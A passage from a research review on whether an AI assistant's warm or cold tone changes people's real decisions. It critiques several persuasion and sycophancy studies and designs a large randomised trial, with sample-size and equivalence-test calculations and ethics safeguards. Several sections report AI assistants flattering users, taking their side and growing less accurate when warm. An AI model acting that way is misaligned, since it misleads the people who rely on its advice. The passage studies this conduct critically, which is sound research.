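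Agreeable people were less likely to drop the budget, possibly because they were siding with the experts, whose advice they had heard first. So wanting to get along with others doesn't always make people follow the assistant.

None of this shows who is most sensitive to tone, because neither paper reports a test of whether warmth affected trusting, literate or agreeable people more. The flood-barrier experiment was also too small to test this well. Its margin of error was about 4.6 points either way for the average effect of warmth, and about 9.2 points for the difference in that effect between tailored and untailored assistants. Comparing two equal groups of participants split by a trait would widen the margin similarly. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many people, so measuring such a difference as precisely as the average effect would require about 1,600 participants instead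 of 407.

### Chatbots that clash with users' values

People might respond to an assistant differently if it seems to share their values. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 336 Americans. Each discussed the defence budget with a chatbot that argued for more spending, argued for less, or stayed neutral. They rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after the discussion.

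One chatbot had instructions to persuade people to increase the budget and another to persuade them to cut it, so the chatbots differed in substance as well as framing, although the researchers describe this as a test of framing alone. The study is more useful for examining whether people become more committed to their views when a chatbot opposes them, which psychologists call a *backfire effect*.

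| | Neutral chatbot | Argued for more | Argued for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberals who moved up** | 13% | 37% | 11% |
| **Liberals who moved down** | 13% | 11% | 35% |
| **Conservatives who moved up** | 26% | 48% | 34% |
| **Conservatives who moved down** | 17% | 12% | 23% |

Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives backfired against the chatbot that argued for cuts. But a quarter of conservatives also moved toward more spending after talking to the neutral chatbot, so the difference is 12 people out of 35 instead of 9. They also report that over half of liberals backfired against the chatbot that argued for more spending, but most of these people had kept their original preference. Only 11% of liberals moved toward less spending after talking to that chatbot, slightly fewer than after the neutral conversation.

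The chatbot that argued for more spending added 24 points to the share of liberals who moved toward more spending and 23 points to the share of conservatives who did, so a clash of values made almost no difference. The chatbot that argued for cuts seemed to work better on liberals. It added 22 points to the share of liberals who moved toward cuts and 6 points to the share of conservatives, but that 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points. The analysis also left out people who had sent fewer than six messages. If the angriest people quit early, the table understates the backfire.

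According to Wise and colleagues, an experiment by Fisher and colleagues found that politically biased models could shift people's budget choices even against their party's position. Knowing about AI gave only weak protection.

### Friendly health advice and health literacy

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether a user trait changes the effect of a friendly style. Their 57 participants read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used emojis, humour and everyday words, while the scientific one used statistics and technical terms. Both versions contained one factual error and linked to accurate sources. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

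The chatbot's style had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with it, how accurate they were or how much they trusted it. Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, did not detectably change the results for agreement or accuracy, but it seemed to affect perceived risk, which was part of the trust measure. People with low literacy tended to find the scientific version riskier than the friendly one, while others tended to find it less risky. People with high literacy tended to check the sources more with the friendly version, and people with low literacy with the scientific one.

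People with low literacy may have clicked to find out more because they didn't understand the scientific answers, which some participants did find hard to follow. If so, the difference came from the vocabulary rather than the lack of warmth. These people might check a friendly answer in plain words less because they understand it, and so miss the error.

The evidence for this difference in checking is very weak. Two thirds of the participants clicked on nothing, while four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical model assumes that the variance of such counts is close to their mean, but here the mean was 3.6 and the variance about 58. A gap that large can make chance differences look highly significant. Degachi and colleagues also fitted 18 coefficients to data from 57 people, only 17 of whom had low literacy. The finding of no effect on reliance is just as uncertain,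 because a sample this small could miss a large effect.

### Are only vulnerable people affected?

The approval experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that the substance of an assistant's replies can sway ordinary adults. In one of the experiments, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective and on people who liked AI. Demographic and personality traits did not significantly change the effect of approval on people's judgements. The researchers conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible.

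The lack of significant moderators is weak evidence that the effect extends beyond a small vulnerable minority, but the size of the effect is stronger evidence. In the imagined disputes, approval made people feel 2.07 points more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody can move more than six points on that scale, so at least a third of participants must have moved to produce that average.

We can learn almost nothing about tone from the same reasoning. Warmth moved people by about 0.12 points on average in that experiment, which could happen if 2% of them moved six points each and the rest didn't move. So we can't extend the conclusion about "almost anyone" from approval to friendliness, and we can't rule out that friendliness strongly affects a few people.

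None of these experiments tested whether tone changes the decisions of lonely or distressed people more than other people's, although these users are the obvious candidates. Even if they are no easier to persuade, they could come to more harm from worse advice, because warm-trained models made more mistakes when users said they were sad.

Evidence is also lacking on very young users. In a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", but the average participant in most of the experiments in this section was about 40.

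## What experiment would settle the question

None of the experiments described so far changed only an assistant's tone and then recorded what people did about their own plans. Such an experiment would be large and expensive, but researchers already have the methods to run it.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for an experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans make choices such as how much money to invest or give away, in some cases after talking to an AI that tended to take their side. The AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected it to push them further apart.

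### A real plan and six replies

Each participant would bring a project they are undecided about and could start within six weeks. Researchers can't ethically decide at random whether to tell someone to resign, so the app builder would need a smaller question, such as whether to spend six weekends building a trial version of her app while keeping her job.

The participant would describe the project and say which way she leans before seeing any advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked for people's leanings first, and those leanings clearly predicted their choices in 29 of 30 tasks. Knowing the leanings would make the comparison more precise and show whether tone matters more to people who are close to undecided.

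A computer would then randomly assign each participant one of six replies, which combine a warm, neutral or cold tone with the verdict "go ahead" or "do not". Six weeks later, the researchers would ask whether the participant had started, changed or dropped the project, and request evidence, such as a photograph or link. Somebody who didn't know which reply the participant got would classify the answer. The main outcome would be whether the participant started. The researchers would count changes separately, because a good objection may improve a plan without stopping it.

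Asking people what they intend to do would be cheaper, but the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) treats stated intent as a likely upper bound on real behaviour. Luettgau and colleagues followed up with participants but relied on self-reports.

### Changing the tone and nothing else

For each project, a model would first write two plain lists, one for each verdict, containing the recommendation, the reasons and how certain the adviser is. It would then write up each list in three tones. The "go ahead" versions might look like this.

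| Tone | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Hi there! Thank you for writing, it's so nice to hear from you. I would build the trial version. Two restaurants have agreed to try it, and six weekends is a small cost. Take care, and have a lovely week!" |
| **Neutral** | "This reply answers the question you sent about your plan for the app. I would build the trial version. Two restaurants have agreed to try it, and six weekends is a small cost. This is the end of the reply." |
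| **Cold** | "You sent a question. I will answer it once and skip the pleasantries. I would build the trial version. Two restaurants have agreed to try it, and six weekends is a small cost. That is all I have to say." |

Each reply has 40 words and contains the same advice. Friendliness takes up words, so the versions without it need uninformative filler to reach 40, which makes the neutral one sound stilted.

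Greetings may be too weak a test of warmth, but stronger warmth is harder to separate from substance. *Mental Health Chatbots*, by Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun, proposes comparing an empathic chatbot with a neutral one that gives identical coping advice. One of the empathic lines is "That makes a lot of sense given what you're going through", which is also a judgement that the user's reaction is reasonable. The equivalent here would be telling the app builder that her wish to build the app makes sense.

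Raters who know nothing about the study would therefore read one version each and write down what it recommends, which reasons it gives and how certain it is. A second model would do the same for every reply, since there would be too many for people to read. If the three versions of a reply didn't match, the researchers would rewrite them. Conlon and Schwardmann used a model in a similar way. They listed 201 considerations that could come up in their tasks, and the model marked which ones the AI raised in 10,019 conversations. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human raters on a sample.

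The raters might agree on what the cold reply states but still feel that its writer dislikes the plan. The researchers should record that impression but not try to remove it, because it is one way tone could change a decision.

Before the main experiment, a separate group of people would rate how warm the replies seem, because asking the participants themselves might draw their attention to the tone. The ratings matter because people found even the neutral assistants in Yazan and colleagues' two experiments fairly warm. On a seven-point scale, a neutral reply should score about 4 and a cold one well below that.

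Kirk and colleagues ran a check of this kind with 297 people before their month-long trial. But their method of changing a model's internal activity wouldn't work for writing the matched replies, because it also changes the substance. On a test of sycophancy, the model scored 37% at the coldest setting they tried and 89% at the warmest.

Each participant would get only one reply, because in a longer conversation people would probably write different things to a warm assistant than to a cold one, and the advice would soon differ too.

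### Separating the direct effect from the indirect one

The six matched replies can measure only the direct effect of tone, because a coin toss decides the verdict. To measure the indirect effect, some participants need a reply from a model that has simply been told to be warm and can give whatever advice it likes. Two further groups make it possible to interpret the result. One gets the reply of a model told to be neutral, and the other gets that same neutral reply rewritten warmly. With invented percentages for the people who start their projects, the comparison looks like this:

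> Neutral model's own reply (50%) → *only the tone changes* → the same reply, rewritten warmly (51%) → *only the substance changes* → warm model's own reply (54%)

The step from 50% to 51% is the direct effect, and the step from 51% to 54% is the indirect effect through substance. A company that told its assistant to be warmer would see the total effect of four points. The rewritten reply has to seem as warm as the warm model's own reply, or the second step would include some effect of tone.

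This leaves out the other indirect route, in which people return to an assistant they like and hear more of its advice. The researchers could let half of each of these three groups keep using their assistant for the six weeks and see whether the gap between the warm and neutral models grows.

One more group should get no reply. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and a version instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to. People with opposite leanings ended up further apart after talking to the more sycophantic version than to the ordinary one, so comparing only those two could suggest that AI advice drives people to extremes. But compared with having no conversation, the ordinary AI brought people 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and the more sycophantic one had no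 significant effect. Similarly, a warm assistant could lead to more new projects than a neutral one even if both led to fewer than no advice would.

### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on the two percentages, p₁ and p₂, that the researchers want to be able to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose 50% of people start their project after a cold reply and 55% after a warm one. The square bracket is then 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 199, and multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 1,560 people per group.

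| Difference from a 50% baseline | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 90 |
| 5 points | About 1,560 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,200 |

With 100 people per group, as in the flood-barrier experiment, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision. Framing research suggests that tone adds less than half that.

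### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If the experiment found no significant effect, people who think tone matters could say that the experiment was too small to detect one. An *equivalence test* addresses this objection. The researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether they can rule out anything larger. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial, describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests. With a threshold of three points, one tests whether the effect is below +3 and the other whether it is above −3. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those values.

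Three points seems a reasonable threshold. Research on message design, adjusted for the gap between intentions and behaviour, suggested an effect of about four points. A five-point threshold would count an effect of that size as too small to matter, so the experiment could never contradict a prediction of about four points.

The researchers would need to test both whether people started their projects and whether they followed the advice. Tone could increase starts after one verdict and reduce them after the other, leaving the total unchanged. The effect of tone would be too small to matter only if it changed each outcome by no more than three percentage points.

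With 6,000 people per tone, or 3,000 for each of the six replies, the 90% interval would extend about 1.5 points either way. If tone had no effect, a comparison of two tones would have about an 80% chance of passing both tests. The same sample would be large enough to detect an effect of about 2.6 points. A threshold of two points would require about 13,300 people per tone.

The six matched replies would therefore need 18,000 people. The other four groups would need 6,000 each, bringing the total to 42,000, or 52,500 if one in five doesn't answer the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants in their 2025 political experiments, so a study of this size is feasible. Paying each person for 45 minutes at £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, would cost about £470,000. Recruiting enough people with a suitable project may be harder than raising the money.

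### Small effects on many decisions

An effect of one percentage point would count as "too small to matter" in this experiment. That is probably right for the app builder, but the effect may matter for a company. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. If one user in 1,000 asks about a decision like hers each week, that is a million decisions, and a one-point shift would change the outcome of about 10,000 of them a week, or roughly half a million a year.

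Some of those changes would be for the better, so the total doesn't measure harm. It may also be too high. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the flattery they are used to and respond only to anything beyond it. If people treat warmth the same way, an unusually warm reply in an experiment would have more effect than an equally warm reply after months of daily use.

### Consent, risk and dropout

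The main ethical problem is that the verdict is random, so half the participants will hear only reasons to go ahead and half only reasons not to. The researchers should accept a project only if both verdicts are defensible and a mistake would be easy to undo, which rules out decisions about medical treatment, debt or leaving a job. Every reason in both lists must be true. Moshirpour and colleagues would also screen out people in crisis and tell everyone where to find help, which would be sensible here.

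Participants should know from the start that their advice will come from an AI and may present only one side. This may make them more cautious, but it should do so in every group. They don't need to know that the study is about tone until it ends, when they should each get both lists of reasons. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues never told participants that the assistant had instructions to argue against the experts. The researchers judged the risk to be low because the city was fictional, but that reason wouldn't apply if the plans were real.

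A cold assistant can also hurt people. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their assistant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Participants in that trial had a button to end a conversation and report harm, and a new study should include one too.

Dropout could distort the result even if nobody comes to harm. Suppose that the warm and cold groups have 100 people each, and 50 in each group start their project. If 10 of the people who didn't start in the cold group are annoyed by the reply and ignore the follow-up, the researchers would count 50 starts among 90 people, or 56%, and conclude that coldness encourages people. This false effect of 5.6 points is nearly twice the three-point threshold.

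Statistical corrections can't reliably make up for missing follow-up answers. If a fifth of each group is missing, the true difference could be 20 points away from the observed one in the most extreme case. It is better to pay people for answering the follow-up, whatever they did, and to keep contacting those who don't reply. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation stayed until the final session, with no difference between the versions. In its *IGL CONSORT Checklist* (2026), a reporting guide for trials, Innovation Growth Lab asks researchers to state how many people each group lost, why, and how they handled missing data in the analysis.

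### Studies that researchers have registered

Researchers often register a trial publicly before running it, which makes it harder to change the question later or hide a disappointing result. No registered trial found so far matches this design, but a few include parts of it.

The trial planned in *Spillover of Empathy* (Che, Fan and Meng, 2026) comes closest to the experiment needed in how it measures behaviour. Participants would have a ten-minute conversation with a high-empathy or low-empathy chatbot, or one on a neutral topic. The trial would then measure how many minutes they spent helping a stranger and how much of a bonus they donated. With 150 to 200 people per group, it can detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 62% in a yes-or-no decision. But it tests whether empathy makes people kinder, not whether they follow advice.

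Just (2025), in *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, registered an experiment on how a chatbot's stance affects people's judgements of ideas. This is close to the app builder's question, but stance concerns what the chatbot says rather than its tone, and the experiment mainly measures how people assess ideas, not whether they try to carry them out. Moshirpour and colleagues plan to isolate tone, but with only about 50 people, and they would measure perceived empathy and trust.

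In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), 800 participants rate AI answers that agree or disagree with them, and a computer pairs each answer with one of ten explanation templates. The wording therefore doesn't vary systematically with whether the AI agrees or is right. A tone experiment could likewise use many different greetings and closings, so the result wouldn't depend on one irritating phrase.

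### What companies could find out themselves

Detecting an effect of one percentage point takes about 39,200 people per group, a number that only a company with its own users could easily reach. Tests of that size already exist in education. *Will They Try Again* reports a randomised trial of ways to encourage students to try again after a mistake, conducted with 164,532 school students inside a tutoring program.

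Companies that make AI assistants could randomly vary the tone for users who agree to take part, then ask them weeks later what they decided. They might not need to ask about some projects, because a company that runs an AI coding assistant can see whether a user reopens the app she was building. It can also see whether people return more often to a warmer version of the assistant, which an experiment with a single reply can't measure.

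Users may dislike the idea of a company experimenting on them, but companies already change the tone of their assistants for everybody at once. That affects more people than an experiment would and, without a comparison group, teaches the company less about how the change affected their decisions. A company also has commercial reasons to publish only convenient results. Registering the tests in advance and giving outside researchers access to the data would help prevent this.
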